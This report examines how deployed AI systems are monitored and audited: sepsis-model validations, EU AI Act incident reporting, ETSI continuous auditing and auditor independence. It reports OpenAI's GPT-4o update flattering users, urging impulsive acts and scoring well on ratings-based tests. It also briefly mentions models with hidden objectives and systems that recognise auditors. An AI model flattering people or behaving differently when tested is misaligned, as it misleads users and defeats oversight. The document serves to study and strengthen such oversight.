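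The fourth design compares patients just above and just below an alert threshold that the hospital already uses. If staff receive an alert at a score of 60, patients who score 59 and 61 are nearly equally ill, but only those at 61 get the extra attention. An analyst fits one line to the deterioration rate for scores below 60 and another for scores above it, then measures the gap between them at 60. If the line for scores below 60 reaches 28% there and the line for scores above it starts at 17%, the alert prevents about 11 deteriorations per 100 borderline patients. This estimate may not hold for a patient who scores 95. If scores update every 15 minutes, a patient at 59 may also pass 60 an hour later and trigger an alert, which makes the two groups' care more alike and the estimated effect too small. The same analysis would suit the health-cost algorithm, which has an automatic cut-off at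 the 97th percentile.

### The Epic sepsis model since 2018

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had checked it thoroughly. The best-known check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, and sepsis followed in only about 12% of the 6,971 hospitalisations with an alert.

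Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis had both an alert and late antibiotics, which is the most informative figure for patients but has had less attention. Staff would therefore have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have speeded up. The analysis did not measure what happens when staff respond to alerts, so even this figure shows only a possible benefit.

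Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of when sepsis begins. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Different definitions can produce widely different accuracy figures even when both sides calculate correctly.

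Two other studies of patients seen in 2019 measured the model's effect on care, with conflicting results. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) reports a retrospective analysis of emergency patients between February and June 2019, which found no effect on how soon patients with sepsis got antibiotics. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial, a stronger design, which ran from August to December at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. The trial assigned 598 emergency patients to standard care or to standard care plus a warning flag in the record and a message to the department's pharmacist.

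| Measure (median) | With warnings (285 patients) | Standard care (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.039 |
| Days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |

Total antibiotic use did not differ between the groups, so staff seem to have treated patients sooner without treating more of them. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* explains that the software silenced alerts for the standard group but recorded when each would have appeared, which gave the trial a record of care without the warnings.

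This result calls for caution because it comes from one emergency department over five months, and the trial can't separate the flag's effect from the pharmacist's. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's representative says the workflow was so effective that the trial ended early and the hospital turned the flags on for everyone. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overestimate the benefit. Still, a model with poor accuracy in Michigan may well have helped patients in Cleveland, where a pharmacist was waiting for the message, which the Michigan result would not have predicted. The Cleveland result does not transfer to a hospital that installs only the flag.

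Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues validated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The hospitals kept calculating the old scores in the background, and the new version did better at every site. The comparison was slightly uneven because only the new version's alerts could affect patients' care and therefore the labels.

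These figures treat a whole hospital stay as one case. Nurses see individual scores, for which the results are much weaker. In Wong and colleagues' study, sepsis followed within four hours of a high score in only 2% to 4% of cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports the same pattern at another site. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

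The 2026 validation does not show whether the second version helps patients. Sepsis stayed about as common as before at all four sites, but this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and faster treatment could save lives without making sepsis rarer. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. With so many hospitals adopting the new version at different times, randomising the order would have allowed a staggered comparison of deaths at little extra cost.

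### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI ran a randomised comparison on a deployed system and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, the company ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and their reactions are compared with those of other users. The update did well on the test's measures, which were ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

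OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, mostly in tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although researchers in the company had discussed the risk. OpenAI chose to rely on the figures over the testers' impressions and released the update to all users on 24 and 25 April.

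*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users soon complained the model had become far too eager to please. OpenAI described more worrying behaviour, saying that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

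OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test failed because it used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings learns to flatter, and the flattery raises its score in a test based on ratings. A larger test would only have measured those ratings more precisely. OpenAI believes that training on ratings and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them separately did not reveal their combined effect.

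OpenAI's first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, conceded that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". A better test would have been to ask users some weeks later whether they had acted on the model's advice and how it had turned out. But a small test can easily miss rare harm. If the update led one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, a test on 50,000 people would have a 61% chance of including no such case, while release to all 500 million weekly users reported in the statement would produce about 5,000.

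OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also plans trials with volunteers before some releases. People who volunteer to try early software are probably not those most at risk from a model that agrees with everything, so these trials cannot replace monitoring outcomes among ordinary users. OpenAI's longer account gives no estimate of how many people were harmed.

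### Incident reports, complaints and appeals

The GPT-4o complaints exposed a fault that OpenAI had no test for. Complaints and incident reports are good for finding such faults because the people who write them don't need to know in advance what to look for. One detailed report can be enough to prove that a failure is possible, but counting reports can't establish how common it is, because nobody knows how many people had the same problem and didn't report it.

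Appeals against decisions have the same weakness. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide 10,000 claims. Two hundred people appeal, and the office overturns 80 of the decisions. Those 80 are 40% of appeals and 0.8% of all decisions, but neither figure is the error rate. The office then reviews a random 200 of the 9,800 decisions that nobody appealed and finds 10 wrong. That suggests about 490 further errors, with a plausible range of roughly 240 to 880. If there were 490, appeals caught about one error in seven.

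The people who don't appeal differ from those who do. Some don't know that software was involved, and some lack the time or the language skills. A lack of complaints from a group may therefore mean that it is badly served. A job applicant whom a model wrongly ranks last usually receives the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and so may not suspect a mistake. People who gain from a mistake also seldom report it.

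Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 73*, the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for widespread infringements, which harm people in several countries.

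The duty has no track record because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Under the 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities, mainly those on systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

How much harm the reporting duty covers will depend on how authorities interpret the word "indirectly". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets it fairly broadly. In one of its examples, a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. But the draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. If a dispatcher overlooks an urgent call because the software has marked too many calls as urgent, the provider could argue that the error was unexpected, and an authority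 could reply that it was foreseeable because dispatchers get tired.

Harm that is visible only in statistics is a more basic problem. Suppose software for ranking emergency calls raises the number of deaths among 10,000 callers from 100 to 110. For any one of the 110 deaths, the chance that the software caused it is about 9%. The draft counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. No single death meets that test, so the provider might have nothing to report even though ten people died because of its product. The extra deaths would show up only in a comparison with callers whom the software did not rank.

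The draft also narrows the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights to those that interfere significantly with the rights on a large scale, such as a hiring system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The aim is to spare authorities large numbers of reports that need no action. A provider therefore has to compare outcomes across groups to know that it has something to report. If it never compares them, it never becomes aware of an incident, and the 15-day reporting period doesn't begin.

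For medical devices, including the hospital's deterioration model, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries are reported separately, under medical device law. That law's definition of an incident expressly includes user errors caused by the device's design, and it also includes inadequate information from the manufacturer. Medical device law may therefore suit ignored alerts better than the AI Act does.

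After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft gives overwritten training data and modified log files as examples of such changes. A company that retrains its model automatically every night could break this rule without anyone noticing, so it should store a copy of each version and its logs.

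A chat assistant that nobody has put to a high-risk use falls outside Article 73. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Authorities don't have to wait for reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

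Companies can learn what has gone wrong elsewhere from public collections such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD separates incidents, in which someone is harmed, from hazards, in which someone could have been. Article 73 covers only incidents. If a pharmacist notices and corrects a dangerous dose suggested by an AI system, the provider does not have to report the fault to the authorities, even though it is worth knowing about. The number of entries in such a collection can rise because AI is causing more harm, because it is being used more, or because journalists are more interested in it.

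### Analysing conversations without exposing users

A chat assistant's conversations are the richest evidence of how it affects people. Users mention that they followed its advice, that the advice went badly, or that they have stopped seeing friends. But employees who read these conversations at random would learn intimate things about strangers. Rao and colleagues list user data analysis as one of several rather disconnected strands of monitoring research, and report that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

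In one approach, a language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as "user asks whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine", and leaves out names, places and other identifying details. A second program groups similar descriptions and discards any group below a minimum size, and a model gives each remaining group a title. The analyst sees only the titles and the number of conversations in each group. If the group about stopping medicines doubles in size in the week after an update, the company has a reason to investigate, even if it had never thought to test for this.

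Privacy protections make harms that affect few people harder to find. A minimum of 1,000 conversations per group hides a danger that affects 40 people. Some systems also add random noise to each count so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. Noise of about 15 conversations hardly alters a count of 50,000 but can hide a rise from 20 to 30. Even without names, descriptions can identify someone whose situation is unusual enough. Users may also object to the analysis however well it protects them.

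Errors by the model that reads the conversations matter most for rare events. Suppose that in 1,000 of a million conversations, a user describes harm from earlier advice. A model that recognises 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 wrongly, for a total nearly eleven times the true number. People can correct the estimate by checking a sample, but they would have to read private conversations, preferably those of users who have agreed to it.

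A conversation is also only a record of what somebody typed. A user who stops writing may have solved the problem, switched to a competitor or come to harm. If people who talk to an assistant every night say they are lonely, the loneliness may have come first. To separate cause from effect, the company can keep a random share of users on the old version and compare the two groups' conversations. A month later, it could ask a sample from each group what they did with the assistant's advice. Those who reply will not be typical of all users, so the company should report how many in each group did not answer.

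## Turning a principle into a repeated measurement

Tests of data, accuracy, robustness and outcomes produce numbers, which an audit must then use to determine whether the system meets a requirement. Accountants began using software for part of this step in the late 1980s, and the method ETSI published for AI in January 2026 has much the same basic design.

### From telephone bills to AI

Auditors traditionally examined a company's transactions weeks or months after they took place. In 1989 Groomer and Murthy proposed a way for auditors to collect evidence continuously from inside a company's database. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018, a reprint of their 1991 paper) describes a system that AT&T Bell Laboratories built for the telephone company's internal auditors, who had to check large computer systems that left no paper records.

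*CPAS/CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) describes the system's basic technique, which was simple. The system sent copies of a billing system's existing reports to a separate workstation, which extracted figures such as the number and total value of the bills. Software then checked whether the figures agreed. The amount billed should equal the amount that came in for billing, minus items that failed checks, adjusted for any change in the amount held back. Suppose items worth $1,000,000 come in, $20,000 of them fail the checks, and the amount held back rises by $5,000. The bills should then total $975,000. If they total only $940,000, $35,000 is missing and the auditor receives an alarm.

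Tests that auditors normally ran once a year could now run every day. Vasarhelyi recommended four levels of alarm, from minor faults in the audit software to a serious crisis that top management must hear about. The team tried a prototype on two very large financial systems and needed the knowledge of far more experts than it had expected. Vasarhelyi warned that most organisations probably lacked the data and experience to set alarm thresholds.

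Auditors of AI systems have the same difficulty with thresholds, and they also lack the accountants' main advantage, an equation that has to balance. Money that enters a billing system must either leave it or still be there, so a missing $35,000 shows that something is wrong. No such equation determines how many deteriorating patients a model should flag or how large a gap between women and men is acceptable.

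### A survey of 35 frameworks and tools

Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, found no earlier work mainly about the continuous auditing of AI. They looked for existing methods that might suit it and scored 35 papers, 22 of which presented a framework and 13 a tool. A paper earned one point for each of six criteria it met: data collection, automation, predetermined criteria, coverage of legal requirements, real-time operation and regular repetition. Seven papers scored five or six points and counted as highly suitable, ten scored three or four, and 18 scored two or fewer. Fewer papers met the criterion of regular repetition than any other.

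The scoring was generous, because a paper could get three points and a "medium" rating without any feature that makes an audit continuous. Data collection, predetermined criteria and legal requirements all counted, though Minkkinen and colleagues acknowledge that these are also part of ordinary audits. They count one tool among the seven highly suitable papers but describe two. FairLearn is free software for measuring and reducing unfair differences between groups, and capAI is a procedure for showing conformity with the AI Act, with a review protocol, a summary data sheet and a scorecard. Neither is a continuous audit on its own, since an engineer has to decide when to run FairLearn and people have to fill in capAI's documents. The search was also not systematic. Still, only a fifth of the papers did well even under lenient scoring, which supports the conclusion that few existing frameworks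 were ready to use.

Later proposals are more specific. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) proposed automated audits that lead an authority to issue or revoke a certificate. It was a forerunner of the ETSI method. *EMERALD* (2025) describes a related approach to the cybersecurity of cloud services. Software collects data at intervals, compares them with a reference and reports deviations. The company then starts repairs and tells the certification body about any major failure. This is easier than auditing AI because many security requirements can be checked with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a service encrypts its stored data.

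*ARC-2* (2026) applies continuous compliance to autonomous robots and includes a protocol for responding safely when a check fails. The protocol matters because a robot lifting a patient can't simply stop when its status changes to "non-conformant".

### The ETSI method step by step

ETSI compares its method with a conventional audit under ISO 19011, the international guidelines for auditing management systems.

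| Stage | Conventional audit | ETSI's method |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors identify them once for each audit | The organisation keeps a standing list, the conformity specification |
| Planning | Auditors set the scope and decide where the risks lie | The provider also turns each requirement into a metric that software can read |
| Evidence | Auditors interview people, observe work and read documents over a set period | Software repeatedly collects logs, model settings and samples of data |
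| Findings | Auditors compare the evidence with the criteria, often using judgement | Software compares each result with its threshold |
| Report | Auditors write a formal report at the end | Software updates the system's status after every cycle |
| Follow-up | Auditors check separately that repairs worked | The next cycle of measurements shows whether they worked |

The conformity specification combines requirements from laws, standards, company policies and customers. If they conflict, binding law comes first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policy. The provider divides the requirements into quality dimensions, which must include accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the avoidance of unwanted bias. For each dimension, it records the risks and writes measurable requirements to address them.

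Each requirement needs at least one metric with a defined unit. If the metric has a pass mark, the provider must justify it by the system's intended use and risk class. The last step before the checks begin is to specify the measurement tool, the data it examines and how long the company keeps the results. All of this goes into one file that also configures the software. Interested parties approve the file at the start, and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.

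The software then runs the measurements at the frequency set for each requirement and whenever the provider deploys a new model. Signs of drift or a security problem can trigger extra measurements. If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status. Otherwise the provider or an outside auditor must withdraw or adjust the status, as in ETSI's example of the sales forecast that failed its drift check. ETSI also describes a "living certificate". A certification body receives the evidence through a live connection, and its software can renew or revoke the certificate automatically.

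The main advantage of automated measurement is speed. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* states that traditional audits typically take place every six to twelve months, while ETSI's software can check a metric every day. The main disadvantage is that software reports only the deviations that someone has defined in advance. An auditor who visits a ward may notice that nurses have turned down the sound on the alerts, even if nobody made this a criterion.

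The EU AI Act does not require this method. ETSI presents it as one way to meet the Act's aims, although it expects future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment. ETSI's specification is not a harmonised standard, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the Act gives little detail on how to evaluate the "continuous compliance" that Article 72 requires.

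### A leak rate of 0.3%

ETSI illustrates the method with an invented company, ACME Support Solutions, whose AI assistant summarises customers' support requests and drafts replies. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers will end up in the summaries or the system's logs.

| Step | ACME's entry |
|---|---|
| Conformity specification | No readable personal data in outputs or logs, citing EU data protection law and Article 15 of the AI Act |
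| Quality dimensions | Privacy and accountability |
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs, with a check every week and at each deployment |
| Metric | Share of outputs and log entries in which the scanner detects personal data, at most 0.5% |
| Measurement | A model that recognises names, plus a search for patterns such as email addresses, on logs and sampled outputs |
| Result for July 2025 | 0.3%, "conformant" |

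The requirement allows no personal data, but the metric allows it in one item out of 200. ACME's engineering team chose this limit and recorded a leak rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. The reason given in the example is that scanners raise false alarms, which often makes a limit of zero impractical. False alarms are a good reason for people to check what the scanner flags, but they do not justify any particular number of real leaks. Neither law that ACME cites contains the 0.5% figure, and customers have no say in it in the example.

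The result also depends on the scanner's errors. If it finds only half of the real leaks and never raises a false alarm, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which is above the limit. If it finds 90% of leaks but wrongly flags 0.2% of clean items, the same measurement means a true rate of only about 0.1%. A pattern search can miss a phone number written out in words, and the model may overlook names that were rare in its training data, so leaks about some groups of customers may go uncounted more often. ACME could measure how many leaks the scanner misses by planting 200 invented names and phone numbers in test outputs. If the scanner found 150 of them and raised no false alarms, its sensitivity would be 75%, and a measured rate of 0.3% would mean a true rate of about 0.4%.

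ETSI's rules require providers to identify known sources of uncertainty and recommend that they quantify the variability. If a measuring tool contains AI, as ACME's scanner does, the uncertainty assessment must cover it. The ACME example gives no error rate for the scanner and no sample size. If the 0.3% came from three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.9%, so ACME could not rule out a rate above its limit. It would need about 5,000 outputs, with 15 leaks, to bring the upper end just below 0.5%.

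A single rate of personal data for outputs and log entries combined can hide a much higher rate in one of them. Suppose the assistant produces a million outputs and nine million log entries, and 3% of the outputs but none of the log entries contain personal data. The combined rate is 30,000 out of ten million, or 0.3%. ACME should therefore report the two rates separately.

Even if 0.3% is the true rate for outputs alone, a million outputs would include 3,000 with personal data, and the limit would allow 5,000. The harm depends on what these outputs contain and who sees them. A draft reply that greets a customer by her own name and a reply that gives her address to a stranger each count as one leak, though the first harms nobody. ACME could set one limit for names in internal logs and allow no confirmed cases of one customer receiving another's data.

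The weekly schedule also leaves a gap. If the assistant produces a million outputs a month and a fault begins the day after a scan, about 200,000 outputs go out before the next one. The check at each deployment would help only if one of ACME's own updates caused the fault. In *Automating Lifecycle Compliance*, Knoblauch and Großmann (2026) extend the method to general-purpose models and promise a "continuously valid" declaration of conformity. Periodic tests cannot fully deliver that, because each result describes only the period it covers.

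*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) finds a similar gap in the AI Act, which does not state how much confidence a finding of conformity requires, how long the finding lasts or what share of failures is tolerable. The paper recommends "a claim with a confidence and a shelf life". With a large enough sample and a scanner of known accuracy, ACME could report with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of July's outputs contained personal data, and let the finding expire after a week or at the next update. A customer would learn much more from this than from the word "conformant". The paper also proposes treating any change to the system's configuration as a substantial modification, which is less attractive because it is much stricter than the Act's definition and could discourage companies from making small repairs.

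### The Fraunhofer trial

In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images. Its developers had trained it on ROCO, a collection of captioned radiology images. Knoblauch and Shrestha took their criteria from a questionnaire by Germany's notified bodies on AI in medical devices. They applied only part of the questionnaire, so the trial does not show that software can take over the whole assessment.

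The method automates collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds and reporting the results. People still have to choose the requirements and decide how to measure them. In the presentation *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch (2023) listed the remaining manual assessment among the method's limits. Knoblauch also acknowledged that translating requirements into metrics can be subjective and that some things that matter for quality can't be measured.

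Some of the notified bodies' questions are difficult to answer automatically. The general requirements in the *Questionnaire* (2024) from Team NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, begin with competence. Software can confirm that an engineer has a training certificate, but a person has to judge whether the engineer understands the system.

The trial is modest evidence because it covers a single system and the people who developed the method ran it. Knoblauch works at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that "played a key role" in writing the ETSI specification, according to the institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. As a proof of concept, the trial can show that the process works, but not that it finds more faults than a conventional audit. A fairer test would put known faults into a system, have human auditors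 and the software each audit it, and count how many faults each found.

Continuous use in a hospital would also be harder than a trial on a research collection. Captions in a research collection can help developers work out the correct answers, but new scans arrive without captions, so doctors would have to label a sample.

### Accountability and human oversight

Critics can object that some principles, such as accountability, are not quantities. Accountability means that someone must answer for harm and has the power to prevent it. ACME lists accountability as a quality dimension but measures it only by the leak rate. ETSI explains this choice by relating accountability to being able to prove that the system works correctly, which is a narrower idea.

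ETSI requires every system to have a named owner with the authority to allocate resources and to accept or reduce risks. Software can check that the record contains a name, but not whether that person could stop a profitable product. For better evidence, the company could run a drill in which the owner orders the shutdown of a test copy of the system, and record how long the shutdown takes and whether anyone demands further approval.

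Human oversight is difficult to measure for a similar reason. Suppose a bank's staff accept 98% of a model's recommendations on loans. If the model is right 98% of the time, they could be catching every mistake or approving almost everything without reading it. To find out, the bank could plant 50 faulty recommendations among the real ones and remove them before they affect any customer. If the staff catch 20, they find an estimated 40% of such errors, with a margin of about 14 percentage points. This measures oversight far better than the acceptance rate does, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An auditor would still have to interview employees in private to learn whether those who often overrule the model get into trouble with their managers.

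ETSI assumes that organisations can consistently interpret the standards, laws and ethical guidelines they select and turn them into measurements for any type of AI system. The dispute over COMPAS is strong evidence against this assumption, because the same tool was fair under one reasonable definition and unfair under another. The method can also exclude awkward requirements before any measurement begins, because a source can enter the conformity specification only if it can yield metrics and contains elements that software or people can audit continuously. If a company accepts a risk instead of reducing it, that risk is no longer part of the assessment.

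A defender can reply that the specification must still cover the essential requirements of the relevant law, and that a written file lets outsiders see what is missing. That is an advantage over an auditor's unstated judgement if someone compares the file with the full list of requirements. A provider could make the comparison easier by listing unmeasured requirements and accepted risks in the file, each with the date a person last reviewed it.

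### Gamed targets and green lights

A measure can become less informative once a company's status depends on it. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) warns that companies under continuous monitoring can behave strategically, as accounting researchers have long recognised. A measure can also improve by accident. If ACME starts recording more technical events in its logs, its combined leak rate falls although the assistant leaks as much as before. Engineers who need a "conformant" status for the next sale have little reason to correct for this effect.

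Companies can also prepare for a one-off assessment, and they need to do well only once. Repeated checks make a false impression harder to keep up, but they also give a company more chances to learn what passes. An auditor can reduce this problem by keeping some test cases secret and using measures that are hard to improve together without real progress. For ACME, these measures could be the leak rate in outputs, the number of planted names that reach a draft reply, and customers' complaints about privacy. More paperwork would help less, because, as *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) argues, extra documentation from a process the provider controls need not amount to independent verification.

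Even an accurate "conformant" status covers only what the company measures. ACME's assistant could pass every privacy check while telling thousands of customers the wrong deadline for a refund. The ETSI method also lets a provider include the status of its suppliers' components in its own assessment. This makes responsibilities clearer, but the assessment can miss faults that arise between components. In CERRE's hospital with four linked systems, Systems A and C could both have kept their "conformant" status after A's update, even though some elderly patients would no longer trigger an alert. To detect this failure, the hospital would need a separate requirement for the linked systems as a whole, such as a minimum share of deteriorating patients over 80 for whom a nurse receives an alert in time.

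People may trust a status from this morning more than a certificate from three years ago, even when both leave out the same risk. That is not a reason to prefer conventional certificates, which can hide the same harm for years, but the provider should show "not measured" as a separate result next to "pass" and "fail". It should also let a serious complaint suspend the status during an investigation, even if every metric is within its limit.

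## Who does the monitoring, and who checks them

A provider that measures its own product may have to withdraw the product's "conformant" status and lose sales if the results are bad. The organisations with the best access to a system often have the most to lose from a bad result, and people who would gain from finding a fault tend to have little access.

### Five parties with different evidence

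A hospital might use a tool that drafts summaries of medical consultations. One company develops the language model, and a second builds the product around it. Patients and a regulator also need the summaries to be right.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Gain from finding a fault | Gain from missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, model internals, changes to the model and its servers | What customers do with the answers | Can repair it for every customer at once | Keeps its release date |
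| Product provider | Prompts, product logs, complaints from all its customers | Training data, what later happened to the patient | Avoids lawsuits and lost contracts | Saves the cost of repair and goes on selling |
| Deployer (the hospital) | Patients' records, doctors' corrections, outcomes | The model, other hospitals' experience | Protects patients and can demand a repair | Avoids disruption and blame for its choice |
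| Affected people | What they said and what happened to them | Often, that AI was involved at all | Correction or compensation | None, unless the error favours them |
| Regulator | Documents and incident reports from many companies | Daily use, unless someone reports it | Does its job and deters others | Avoids a dispute it may lose |

Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that nobody can see all of a complex AI system. Even the developer can't see a large part of it. A work that Rao and colleagues reviewed points out that developers don't know how people use a model unless a customer monitors that use and shares the findings.

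Suppose an update to the language model makes the tool omit from its summaries drug allergies that patients mention only in passing, about once a month at each of 50 hospitals. A hospital that notices its one bad summary will probably blame chance or the doctor who signed it. The provider would see about 50 errors a month if every hospital reported them, but it may not know that the model has changed. The developer knows when it updated the model but doesn't know that any summaries are wrong. To find the cause, someone has to compare the date of the update with the dates of the errors. That requires either a contract that obliges the three organisations to share this information or an outsider with access to both the update history and the error reports.

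They may also prefer not to look, because a hospital that documents the missing allergies and keeps using the tool may be easier to sue than one that never checked. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's audits of hiring software, discusses this kind of "deliberate ignorance" and notes that it is common enough to have its own subfield of social science.

### Independence and the access it requires

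A checker is independent if its income and prospects do not depend on what it finds, and if the organisation it examines cannot choose what it looks at or stop it from reporting a fault. Independence is a matter of degree. A hospital's safety committee is independent of the vendor, but not of the managers who bought the product. An auditor the vendor pays is more independent than the vendor's own engineers, but less so if the vendor is a large client that could switch auditors next year.

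| Arrangement | Access an outsider needs | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring by the provider or deployer | None | Full access and fast repairs | The organisation picks the measures and can keep bad results to itself |
| Self-monitoring with a periodic outside audit | Stored logs, documents, interviews, a test interface | A stranger checks the results and how staff obtained them | Faults can last until the next visit, and the organisation can prepare for it |
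| Outside access to live evidence | A continuous feed of logs, or a test interface to the version in use | The outsider can look at any time | Expensive, and personal data can leak from a second place |
| Monitoring by a public authority | Legal power to demand any of the above, and sometimes model internals | Can compare companies and punish them | Depends on budgets, expertise and political priorities |

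The AI Act combines several of these approaches. Under Article 72, providers monitor their own systems. Notified bodies also audit some systems periodically, and public authorities can intervene. ETSI's "living certificate" would give a certification body live evidence.

The easiest access to give an auditor is a test interface for sending inputs and receiving answers, because it exposes neither patients' records nor the model's design. Tests of this kind, called "black-box" tests, are informative only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone else. Tests through Anthropic's API, for instance, would have missed the 2026 faults in Claude Code. A company could also recognise the auditor's account and treat it better. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the emissions scandal at Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected official tests. Auditors can use ordinary customer accounts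 to make their tests harder to recognise.

The auditor needs activity logs to learn what happened to real users, but the logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. The company may also have promised business customers not to share them at all. Removing names doesn't always protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help a third party work out who its user was. If an agent booked a flight from a small airport at 6.10 and cancelled a dentist's appointment in the same town at 6.12, a neighbour might recognise the person. A company can give the auditor monthly totals instead, but the auditor can use these only to answer questions they thought to ask beforehand.

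Model internals and training data are the hardest to obtain, because companies treat them as trade secrets. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, internal teams typically have full ("white-box") access, outside auditors have partial ("grey-box") access, regulators have one or the other, and independent researchers and users have only black-box access. Competition is making companies more restrictive.

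How much this matters depends on the fault. An outsider can prove that the tool omits allergies by testing it with invented consultations, but hidden behaviour is much harder to find this way. Rao and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but an outsider who doesn't know what triggers a behaviour can easily test a model for weeks without seeing it.

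### Five barriers to monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort the obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring into five groups: missing standards, poor visibility, the pace of change, incentives and cost.

Participants in the NIST workshops were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong, because they had no standards to follow. One asked whether anyone had assessed the existing commercial monitoring tools. Another could not build shared monitoring software because metrics were calculated differently for each use of AI in the organisation. Incident reports also lack standards. Each public database has its own criteria, and some participants did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

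An employer may not know which AI systems it should monitor, because employees who have an approved tool may still use personal accounts for some questions. A company that sends data to another company's application may also be unable to see what the application does with the data.

Rapid growth in the use of an AI system also increases its reviewers' workload. A hospital that produces 1,000 AI summaries a week needs half an hour of staff time to check 1% of them at three minutes each. If it extends the tool to every department and produces 50,000 a week, it needs 25 hours. Many organisations will then have another language model do the checking, which introduces errors of its own.

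The incentives to monitor are often weak. One participant said that suppliers have no reason to build monitoring unless customers want it enough to pay for it. Companies also have little to gain from reporting incidents of a kind that their competitors don't report. Procedure can delay even willing organisations. One participant described waiting months for approval of studies harmless enough to be exempt from the usual rules on research with people.

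Monitoring also takes computing time and skilled labour, especially when agents carry out long tasks. An organisation that cannot hire experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident. In future, developers may even have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model because its reasoning is easier to monitor. One of the reviewed works calls this trade-off a "monitorability tax".

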